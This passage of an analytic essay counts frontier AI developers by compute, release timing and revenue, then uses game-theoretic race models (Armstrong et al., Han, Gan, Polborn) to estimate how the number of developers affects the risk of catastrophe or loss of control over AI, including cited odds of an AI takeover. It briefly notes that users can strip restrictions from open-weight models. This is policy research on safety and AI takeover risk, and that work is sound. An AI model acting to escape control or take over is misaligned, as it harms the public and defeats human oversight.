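The effective number of developers is one divided by 0.222, or 4.5. If five developers had equal shares of 0.2, the squares would add up to 0.2 and the effective number would be 5. The number is lower here because squaring gives most of the weight to the big shares. OpenAI's share is less than three times SpaceXAI's, but its square is eight times as large.

Within Epoch's ranges, the effective number of developers could be as low as about 3.6 if compute is divided most unequally, or as high as about 4.9 if it is divided most equally. Either extreme is unlikely, because all five estimates would have to be wrong in a particular way. Including the missing Chinese developers would probably raise the effective number by less than the head count. If three of them each had the equivalent of 300,000 H100s (an invented figure), the head count would rise from five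 to eight and the effective number from 4.5 to 5.7.

The field is more concentrated when measured by revenue. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. If OpenAI and Anthropic had equal revenue and the six Chinese firms divided theirs evenly, the eight would have an effective number of 2.4.

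The effective number can also fall without any company leaving. If OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their computing power in 2026 while the other three doubled theirs, the number would drop from 4.5 to 3.8. Something like this may be happening, since according to Epoch, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Which figure to use depends on how field size affects risk. The effective number is the better guide to the hazard externality, which depends on how much each developer has at stake. If stakes are proportional to computing power, the average share of an industry-wide loss, weighted by size, is the sum of the squared shares, or 22 per cent. That is only slightly more than the 20 per cent that five equal developers would each bear. For an agreement, however, SpaceXAI counts as one whole developer, because it could break a common rule as easily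 as OpenAI could.

### Entries, exits and reversals since 2023

OpenAI was the only frontier developer at the end of 2023, whether the limit is three months or six. It released GPT-4 in March, and no other developer released a model of that quality that year. Google announced one in December but did not release it until February 2024. Open models were much further behind. On SemiAnalysis's scale, where 100 is the best result of the period, Meta's Llama 2 averaged 39.9, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model below GPT-4 in OpenAI's range, averaged 75.7. But xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral all started in 2023.

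Google and Anthropic caught up with GPT-4 early in 2024. That March, Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a Californian start-up that had ranked its own model second in the world the previous November. Inflection survived but stopped trying to build the best model. Meta came close to the leaders in July, when its Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind by Raschka's measure. DeepSeek matched GPT-4o in December.

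DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, 130 days after the first proprietary model at that level. xAI reached the leading group in the same year. Meta fell behind when its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in the spring, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then tried to hire top researchers with enormous pay packages. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counted four substantive providers of closed models in its review of 2025. The Arena votes of March 2026 are consistent with that count. Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another, which means voters would prefer the first to the fourth only 53 per cent of the time.

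xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026. This removed an independent company but not a developer, because the laboratory went on building models under its new owner. It had fallen behind by then and returned in August, when Artificial Analysis, in *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026), placed it level with OpenAI and behind only Anthropic. Google slipped too. It went more than seven months without a new proprietary model above its smaller Flash class, then came back at the end of September with one that equalled OpenAI's best and scored 23 points more than its own predecessor, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports. The lead itself changed hands quickly that autumn. An Anthropic model was first on 27 October and a Google model on 28 October, and by 18 November Google was third. Amazon, until then mainly a supplier of computing to other laboratories,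 joined the six-month group on 1 December.

Since 2023, the field has grown from one developer to three by the strictest rule and from one to about seven by the six-month rule. Most of the changes have been companies falling behind and catching up again. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI each lost ground for months and then recovered it, and all three kept large fleets of chips throughout. A leading developer deciding whether it can safely slow down would be unwise to ignore such a company just because its current model is five months old. For questions about racing, the six-month count of about seven or the compute count of five is therefore more useful than the strictest count of three.

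Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral matter less in the race for first place, but they still matter for any limit on what developers sell. A customer that wants an AI agent without a human-approval rule may only need a model that is good enough for the job. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on the Intelligence Index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall them, and users can remove the company's restrictions. At least eleven developers have to agree to a rule of this kind.

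### How independent they are

Some of the companies in these counts rent computing from their competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from Oracle, the cloud company CoreWeave, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also build their own models. Google rents computing to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all of which compete with Google DeepMind.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the oddest of these arrangements, in which Anthropic rents all of SpaceXAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1, and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, nearly half of SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025. Moving that compute from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the table above would cut the effective number from 4.5 to 4.2. SpaceX has since rented capacity to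 Google as well.

Several of the companies that rent computing power to frontier developers also own shares in them. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google also owns a stake. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after that company's restructuring in October 2025. The following month, Microsoft pledged to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia, which sells chips to most frontier developers, pledged up to $10 billion.

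Part-ownership weakens the incentive to hurry, because a company that takes business from a rival it partly owns is taking some of it from itself. In the earlier two-developer example, with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, haste raised A's payoff from 50 to 72 when B was careful. If A also owned a fifth of B, A would get 60 from being careful and 75.6 from haste, so the gain would shrink from 22 to 15.6, but A would still hurry. Renting computing power to a rival has the opposite effect, because the landlord earns more when the tenant trains bigger models. Neither kind of tie amounts to control. Amazon and Google have large stakes in Anthropic and still release models that compete with it.

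The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so an interruption there would slow every American developer at once. Relying on the same few suppliers also makes developers easier to govern than their number suggests, because a government could enforce a common rule through a few chip makers and cloud companies instead of applying it to each laboratory.

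Followers may depend on leaders for knowledge too. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, which costs much less than discovering the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. Epoch lists distillation, along with hiring, as a way Chinese and open-model companies keep up. To the extent that followers rely on distillation, a pause by the leaders would slow them as well, and there would be less reason to fear that somebody else would simply take the lead. Distillation also makes accidents less independent, because a model trained on another's answers can pick up its faults. How much of the followers' progress comes from distillation is unknown, so any estimate of the number of independent developers is very uncertain.

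### Two countries, and the firms that use AI

There are fewer countries than companies under every rule. All three developers within three months of the best model are American. The six-month rule adds China, with Moonshot, and the twelve-month rule adds France, with Mistral. The 16 developers in Artificial Analysis's chart come from the same three countries: eight from the United States, seven from China and one from France. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its owner is American.

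In a story like Christiano's, where neither of two great powers can stop unless the other does, the relevant number is how many countries are at the frontier. That has been two since DeepSeek caught up in late 2024, although China's best open-weight models may be most of a year behind on private tests. Many more states can use advanced AI, because any government can buy access to a closed model or download an open one.

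Far more firms deploy AI than develop frontier models. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. That is some 300,000 of the roughly 1.5 million firms of that size. In the United States, the Census Bureau's business survey found that 3.7 per cent of firms used AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023 and 9.7 per cent did in August 2025. The country has around six million employers, so the 2025 share amounts to more than half a million firms.

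Together the two surveys imply that nearly 900,000 firms use AI, or about 80,000 for each of the eleven developers within twelve months of the frontier. Both surveys are more than a year old and leave out Asia, which has a large share of the world's businesses, so the real ratio must be higher. However, most of these firms are very different from the companies in the Production Web. The surveys count a company as an AI user whether it uses a chatbot to draft letters or lets software run its purchasing.

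Computing power is also less concentrated than the race for the best model suggests. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that the five largest developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, with OpenAI alone using 10 to 15 per cent. The computing power not used by these five ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, copies of open-weight models and specialised AI for fields such as biology and robotics.

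That estimate depends on how quickly new chips go into service. Epoch mainly assumes a three-month delay between sale and use, which puts about 16 million H100 equivalents in use worldwide. The five developers' 6.1 million, from Epoch's September figures, would be 38 per cent of that. With a six-month delay, the total falls to 12 million and the share rises to 51 per cent. On either assumption, about half or more of the AI hardware in use was outside the five, though it was spread among many owners and often committed to other work.

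## Race models in which the number of teams can be varied

A race model that takes the number of teams as an input lets us estimate, under stated assumptions, how much it matters whether the frontier has three developers, by one count, or seven, by another. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the best-known one in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and economists such as Gan still draw on it.

### How the race works

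In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which measures how fast it could go without precautions. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

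Complete safety therefore lowers a team's score by one point, and μ determines how much that point matters. If μ is 2, the most capable team possible can take every precaution and still tie with an average team that takes none. If μ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat the strongest by taking fewer precautions.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when losing is as bad to it as a disaster. The failure probability here is the chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster, given that some team finishes the race, however long that takes.

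### When teams don't know how capable they are

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its score rises by ε and its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the expected gain is ε*es*/μ. But the team would have won anyway 1/*n* of the time, and in those cases its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.

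If the gain is larger than the loss, every team cuts its precautions further. They stop when the two are equal:

*es*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*) when μ is less than *en*. When μ is *en* or more, teams choose complete safety and the risk is zero.

Adding teams reduces what each team loses by cutting safety but doesn't change what it gains. A team with many rivals rarely wins, so its own carelessness rarely matters, and it has less reason to be careful.

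The risk depends on the enmity between teams (*e*) multiplied by the number of teams (*n*), so halving either one reduces the risk equally. Six teams with an enmity of 0.5 are as dangerous as three with an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust and sharing discoveries, as well as encouraging teams to merge.

### When teams know their own or everyone's capability

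If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader needs to consider only the second-place team, whose capability is lower by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team must lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ to overtake it, and this is also the value it would get from winning. Losing would give it (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. It prefers to lose as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6.

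More teams make this race more dangerous by narrowing the lead. With *n* teams, the top team's average lead over the second is μ/(*n* + 1). If μ is 2, the average lead is 0.67 with two teams, 0.50 with three and 0.29 with six. The average risk over all possible leads is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when μ is less than *e*. When μ is larger, the formula has a further term, (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ), because safety can't exceed 1 however large the lead.

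In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability and chooses *s* = *c*/*k*, up to a maximum of 1, where *k* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1. The risk is 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*k*) if μ is less than *k*, and *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

These are the risks for *e* = 1 and μ = 2.

| Teams | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
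| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 6 | 67% | 71% | 72% |
| 100 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In this model, a small field is safer than a huge one, but much of that advantage is lost by the time there are six teams. With no information, going from three teams to six adds 33 percentage points to the risk, slightly more than going from six to a hundred. With full information, going from three to six adds 19 points and going from six to a hundred adds 26.

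The estimated risk also depends on how many frontier developers there are, which is uncertain. With three teams, the number within three months of the best model, the risk is 33 per cent with no information and 53 per cent with full information. With seven, roughly the number within six months, it is 71 per cent and 75 per cent respectively.

The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or *e* for real developers. With full information and *e* = 1, the risk is 88 per cent for three teams and 93 per cent for six if μ is lowered to 0.5, and 14 and 25 per cent if μ is raised to 10. The number of teams makes the least difference in percentage points when skimping on precautions is so effective that even a few teams take hardly any.

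Teams also gain more from an agreement when the race is more dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model by having every firm promise to give any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If every firm pledges all of these profits, none gains by winning and all choose complete safety. A firm prefers this to racing if it doesn't mind the donation too much.

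For *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 and full information during the race, their formula implies that two firms would sign if each considered the donation up to 42 per cent as bad as a disaster. The limit rises to 54 per cent for three firms and 71 per cent for six. But the pledge takes effect only if every firm joins, and the model leaves out the added difficulty of getting six signatures instead of two.

### When more teams make the race safer

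Adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than skimping. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.7 per cent for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five.

This happens because only teams whose capability is below *k* take risks. The most capable team always wins, so a disaster is possible only if every team is below *k*. A larger field is more likely to contain at least one team at or above *k*. If *k* stayed at its two-team value of 1.5, the chance that every team was below it would fall from 14 per cent with two teams to 0.7 per cent with five.

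But *k* rises with the number of teams, *n*, because a team with more rivals needs to be stronger before it feels safe from them. The overall risk is the chance that every team is below *k*, multiplied by 1/(*n* + 1), the average risk when that happens.

| Teams | *k* | Chance that every team is below *k* | Average risk if so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 14.1% | 33.3% | 4.7% |
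| 3 | 2.0 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 15.3% | 20.0% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 23.7% | 16.7% | 4.0% |
| 6 | 3.5 | 44.9% | 14.3% | 6.4% |

Three or four teams are safest here, and six are more dangerous than two. If μ is 10, the risk keeps falling as the number of teams rises to six, but it is already below 1 per cent with two. The exception also disappears if teams can see one another's capabilities. For *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk with full information is 12 per cent for two teams, 17 per cent for three and 31 per cent for six.

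Relying on this exception for AI would be unwise. Developers can compare their released models on public tests but can't see what their rivals haven't released, so they are somewhere between knowing only their own capability and knowing everyone's.

### Does it help to know how rivals are doing?

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. No team can then tell that it is weak and needs to gamble, or that a rival is close behind. Knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own at maximum enmity, but it can be safer at lower enmity. Two teams with *e* = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, for instance, face a 67 per cent risk with full information and a 78 per cent risk if each knows only its own capability.

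In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck in a race between two states. Its decisiveness parameter measures how strongly a lead affects the chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 6, a state that leads by 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time, and at 60 it almost always wins. The original model corresponds to infinite decisiveness.

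Ignorance is still safest in this version, but full information is more dangerous than private information only if the race is highly decisive. In an example with enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, this happens above a decisiveness of about 6. Below that level, the main effect of full information is that states far behind see how far behind they are and stop taking risks to catch up. Above it, the larger effect is that close rivals see how close they are and cut their precautions.

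Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without revealing how few it had. The United States believed it was far behind and built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, was public and showed that the two countries were close in space technology. The United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later.

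The current AI race doesn't look very decisive, since the lead changed hands within days in the autumn of 2026 and companies that fell months behind have caught up. If that is right, public test results probably do more good than harm at present. That could change if the route to a decisive advance became clear. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive in this way. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk and the work was secret.

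Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's safety matters too, the hazard externality grows and each state chooses a lower level of safety. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both contribute equally to overall safety, dropping the assumption reduces the level each chooses by up to 45 per cent. Commercial AI resembles this version more than the original, because every developer releases models and any of them could cause harm. The effect would presumably be stronger with six developers, although the paper models only two states.

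### One unsafe developer is enough

The models above assume that teams work out their best choice in advance. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that developers copy whichever approach earns more. An unsafe developer skips the precautions that a safe one pays for. This saves money and lets it work faster, 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. Conditionally safe developers start out safe and become unsafe once they see a rival acting unsafely.

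In a short race where the final prize is worth far more than any income along the way, *n* developers share the prize equally whether all are safe or all are unsafe. If all are unsafe, they get it 1.5 times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. They are better off all being safe if *p* is above 33 per cent, whatever the value of *n*.

Safe behaviour spreads, however, only if it earns more than unsafe behaviour across all the possible mixtures of safe and unsafe developers. A safe developer gets a share of the prize, 1/*n*, only if every rival is also safe. An unsafe developer beats all the safe ones and splits the prize equally with any other unsafe ones. Its share ranges from the whole prize, if it is the only unsafe developer, down to 1/*n*, if all are unsafe, and the possible shares add up to *H* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. Safety spreads if 1/*n* > 1.5(1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently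 if *p* > 1 − 1/(1.5*nH*).

| Developers | Safety is better for all above | Safety spreads above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 88% |
| 4 | 33% | 92% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% |
| 6 | 33% | 95% |

Between the two thresholds, developers come to behave unsafely, which leaves them all worse off. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, and that one is enough to win the race. Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race, because the unsafe developer takes the lead in the first round and keeps it.

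As in the other model, the first few competitors do most of the damage. Going from two developers to three raises the level of danger at which safety spreads by 10 percentage points, and going from three to six raises it by another 8. In this model, though, even two developers are safe only if an unsafe one is very likely to ruin itself, so a small field offers little protection if speed alone decides the winner.

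In a long race, developers care more about the income they earn along the way. The number of developers matters differently here, because each pays for its own precautions while the market stays the same size. Suppose that each round the market is worth 6, precautions cost each developer 1, and nobody detects unsafe work. Two developers are then better off both being safe if *p* is above 33 per cent. With three, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, and with six, precautions would cost as much as the whole market is worth. The effect would be weaker if developers shared the cost of safety research.

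These comparisons count only the developers' earnings, so "better off" doesn't include the public. Including harm to other people would make safety the better choice at lower levels of risk. The model's prediction about group size hasn't held consistently when AI agents play a version of the game. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) found no steady change in unsafe choices as the number of players grew.

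### What these models leave out

Teams in the Armstrong model choose their safety level once, so they can't slow down, watch how the others respond and speed up again if a rival cheats. Han and colleagues allow conditional safety, but an early lead can't be recovered in their short race. Real developers release AI models several times a year and have repeated chances to respond to each other, as the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. Leaving out these repeated chances could make small fields look too dangerous, because a developer can keep track of two rivals more easily than twenty.

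The models also give every team the same prospects at the start, but real developers differ widely in computing power, and some of the smaller ones have little chance of leading. If all teams know each other's capabilities, those that can't reach second place don't affect the risk, however many there are. Three nearly level developers would be more dangerous than ten with one far ahead. On this model, the closeness of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is therefore more worrying than the number of companies trailing them.

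Differences between developers don't always reduce the danger. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, when states differed in how much they feared a disaster, the more careful state also took fewer precautions if its rival was careless. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran Han's two-player race in populations of 100 to 1,024 players. They found much less unsafe behaviour when a few players competed with many others and most competed with only a few. When everyone had the same number of rivals, the pattern of connections made almost no difference. Frontier developers nearly all compete with one another, so they probably wouldn't get much of this benefit.

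These models also don't explain why there are *n* teams. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that if teams must pay to compete and the winner takes everything, only the strongest will take part, so the number is unlikely to be very large. A change that brings in more teams may also change other features of the race. For example, a more valuable prize could attract new developers and make existing ones more reluctant to lose, which would raise both *n* and *e*. Comparing three teams with six while holding *e* fixed would then understate the difference.

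Finally, the harm in these models comes from a single disaster or setback. The models include no deployers and no delegation, so they leave out the slow loss of control in the competitive-erosion stories. That loss of control could happen even if every developer chose *s* = 1.

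## Economic models of 2026: two, three, four or more laboratories

Economists have built newer race models with a calendar, a prize and a discount rate, and these give a more concrete estimate of each extra developer's effect. In the main case of Gan's model, the most detailed of them, the chance of a catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Other models differ even on the direction of the effect, and in one of them two developers are more dangerous than six. Much of the difference comes from what each model holds constant when a developer joins.

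### How a laboratory chooses its speed

Gan's model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. The failure probability is the chance of a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI during that period.

Each laboratory divides its computing power among capability research (training stronger models), safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5 per cent. The laboratory chooses a fixed share for capability research, up to 95 per cent, and customers get the rest. A laboratory that halves its capability research share from 50 to 25 per cent takes only four months longer to finish (22 months instead of 18), partly because computing power doubles every six months.

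The hazard at any moment is the monthly rate of catastrophe. Part of it comes from using powerful models, and the rest from training stronger ones whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both parts, and a year of it lowers the hazard at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. Going slowly therefore gives a laboratory more time for this research before the most dangerous stages, but exposes everyone to the existing models for longer.

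The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the monthly hazards. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ, so an *H* of 1.39 means a 75 per cent chance. The value of a month, *V*, is how much *H* falls if the whole industry takes one month longer. When laboratories use half their computing power for research, *V* is 8.3 per cent, meaning that a month's delay lowers *H* by 0.083. When they use 11 per cent, *V* is only 5.0 per cent, because they have already avoided much of the danger that more delay could remove.

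Laboratories hurry mainly to win a prize for commercial leadership. A year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. With two rivals, its chance of winning is a third if all three are level and 55 per cent if it is a year ahead of both. Win or lose, each laboratory also keeps a business worth a third of the prize, but a catastrophe destroys the prize and all the businesses.

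### The racing condition

Suppose *N* laboratories all spend the same share on research, and one of them considers speeding up enough to finish a month earlier. It weighs one cost against two gains:

1. The extra speed adds *V*/*N* to the cumulative hazard, because each laboratory accounts for one *N*th of the industry's total.
2. Its rewards arrive a month sooner, which is worth *r*, the monthly discount rate. Gan sets this at 0.25 per cent.
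3. Its odds of winning the prize improve, which is worth κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Here κ measures how strongly a month's head start affects the odds, *N* − 1 is the number of rivals, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain.

The laboratory speeds up until the cost equals the gains. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the racing condition:

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

The right-hand side is the hurdle *V* must reach before a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay. With three laboratories, κ is 7.5 per cent and π is one-half, so the hurdle is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5, or 8.3 per cent.

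A rule that applies to every laboratory removes most of this, because nobody gains a head start and the industry takes the whole hazard into account. The hurdle is then just *r*, 0.25 per cent. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so it does not change the racing condition.

| Laboratories | π | Hurdle, per cent a month | Research share | Takeoff period | Failure probability |
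|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3/5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 1/2 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 3/7 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 3/8 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number, common rule | | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The prize's share of the total, π, falls as more laboratories join because each adds its own business to the total. But the number of rivals to beat grows faster than π falls, so the hurdle still rises.

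With a single laboratory, the formula gives a hurdle of *r*, the same as under a common rule, and a failure probability of 6 per cent. The second laboratory adds 47 percentage points to that probability, the third 22 and the fourth 6. The older race models have the same pattern.

In the model, a fifth laboratory does not make the race faster, but only because research is capped at 95 per cent of computing power, with the other 5 per cent set aside for safety. Four laboratories already want to devote more than 95 per cent to research, so they reach the cap and have no computing power left to sell to customers. Real developers need revenue to pay for their chips, but the model leaves out what they earn from customers during the takeoff period. If it included this revenue, four laboratories would probably use less than 95 per cent for research, and a fifth could then still make the race faster.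 The lack of change between four and five laboratories is therefore weak evidence that a fifth or sixth competitor would be harmless. For six laboratories the formula gives a hurdle of 14.0 per cent.

In this model, the number of laboratories matters mostly because they compete for the prize. Going from two laboratories to four raises the contest's part of the hurdle from 4.5 to 9.6 per cent, but raises *Nr* only from 0.5 to 1.0. With three laboratories, the failure probability is 75 per cent. It would be 12 per cent if they had no prize to win by being early, and 33 per cent if they still competed for the prize but each counted all the harm from its own speed.

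Making the prize depend less on speed can lower the probability of failure as much as removing a competitor. If a head start affected the odds of winning half as strongly, three laboratories would have a failure probability of 49 per cent, slightly less than two laboratories have in the main case. A common rule that could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months would bring it to 47 per cent.

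Publishing all capability research immediately would go further. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each would slow to the pace of the common rule, no matter how many laboratories there were. Gan treats this as an ideal. Real releases come late, leave things out and help foreign rivals.

### Where the 75 per cent comes from

The figure for three laboratories is an assumption, so only the figures for other numbers of laboratories are results. Gan took the 75 per cent from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation from August 2026. He then chose κ so that three competing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research, the full-speed path that carries the 75 per cent risk.

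The original passage gives its numbers "for the sake of example". It imagines risk assessors who expect the takeoff to last 18 months at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They think the chance could fall to around 40 per cent, with the United States still ahead of China, if companies had to show that their work was safe enough to continue. AI Futures Project mentions three frontier companies only when it turns the 40 per cent into a limit for each one, which comes to roughly 1 per cent per company per month over the 18 months. The 75 per cent is therefore a judgement about a scenario and isn't derived from the number of companies.

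The result for three laboratories would change if the same 75 per cent were attached to a different number of companies. If the example had been about five, κ would have to be about 4.7 per cent instead of 7.5 to make five laboratories race at the same speed. The hurdle for three would then be 5.4 per cent, and interpolating between Gan's published results gives a failure probability of about 56 per cent. The model is therefore better evidence that risk rises with the number of laboratories than of how high the risk is with three.

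Gan also tries a starting failure probability of 25 per cent, the figure that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The hurdle for three laboratories then falls to 1.7 per cent, and the formula implies about 1.1 per cent for two and 2.3 per cent for four, so more laboratories still means more speed. A common rule would reduce the failure probability from 25 to 3.8 per cent, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case.

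The prize explains less of the racing in this milder case. Without it, three laboratories would still devote 5.2 per cent of their computing power to research, compared with 0.33 per cent in the main case. If the starting figure were below about 12 per cent, discounting and the hazard externality would lead them to use more than half for research even without the prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. At those estimates, the race in this model would be fast but much less dangerous.

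The length of the takeoff also affects how much a fourth laboratory matters. If κ stays at 7.5 per cent and the takeoff lasts 12 months at full speed instead of 18, three laboratories already reach the cap, so a fourth can't speed them up. If it lasts 36 months, three laboratories spend only 33 per cent on research, which leaves more room for a fourth to make things worse.

### When each laboratory brings its own danger

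In the main version, the laboratories divide a fixed total hazard among them, as if each newcomer made everyone else's models safer. Gan's second version instead has each laboratory carry a third of the original hazard whatever the number, so a fourth adds to the total. The racing condition becomes:

*V* = 3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)π

Each laboratory now adds the same amount of danger by speeding up, however many rivals it has, so the hazard externality no longer raises the hurdle as laboratories join. The hurdle peaks at three laboratories because what each gains from the contest rises up to that number and then falls as its chance of winning shrinks.

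| Laboratories | Hurdle, per cent a month | Total hazard at a given speed, compared with three | Approximate failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 0.67 | 56% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 8.0 | 1.33 | 83% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 1.67 | 87% |

The hurdles follow from the formula, and the probabilities are interpolated from Gan's results for the main version. With four laboratories, each goes slightly slower than with three, but the danger added by the fourth outweighs the slowdown. Gan finds that total risk rises with each added laboratory from one to five, but warns that this holds for these numbers and is not a general rule. The same calculation for six gives about 89 per cent.

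In this version, a developer could truthfully report that it became more careful as the field grew, even though the public faced more danger. This holds only to the extent that laboratories fail for separate reasons.

### Why two developers could be worse than six

Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. Each developer in his model decides how much freedom to give its AI. More freedom makes the AI more competitive, but beyond some unknown level it causes a catastrophe for everyone. The danger depends only on the developer that allows the most freedom. Any other developer can therefore loosen its restrictions to match and become more competitive without adding risk, so all of them end up allowing the same amount of freedom.

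A developer at that level gains a better chance of winning if it goes further, but also risks catastrophe. In Polborn's worked example, the danger rises in proportion to the freedom allowed, and the failure probability is the chance that the developers' chosen level turns out to be past the unknown limit:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *N*(*N* + *w*) / (α*w*(*N* − 1)))

*N* is the number of developers, *w* is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how strongly a small advantage affects who wins. With *w* at 0.1 and α at 30, the risk falls from 42 per cent for two developers to 39 for three, 35 for four and 29 for six. A sole developer takes no risk because it has no competitors.

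The hazard externality doesn't drive this result, because a developer can't share out the main loss from a catastrophe. In Polborn's words, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". But the reward for recklessness shrinks with more rivals, because a slight advantage is less likely to be decisive against five than against one.

In Polborn's model, this pattern is guaranteed only if winning is worth no more than avoiding a catastrophe (a *w* of 1 or less). That condition may fit a person who fears for their life better than a company that could win an enormous market and has only its existing business to lose. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth three times the existing business. If we set both *w* and α to 3 in Polborn's formula, the risk is 47 per cent for two developers, 50 per cent for three, 49 per cent for four and 45 per cent for six.

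With a prize worth three times the business, the reward for recklessness in Polborn's model is proportional to (*N* − 1)/(*N*(*N* + 3)), which is largest at *N* = 3. The contest term in Gan's second version contains the same expression. Both models treat how hard each developer pushes in the same way, but Gan adds up the resulting dangers, while Polborn counts only the most reckless choice.

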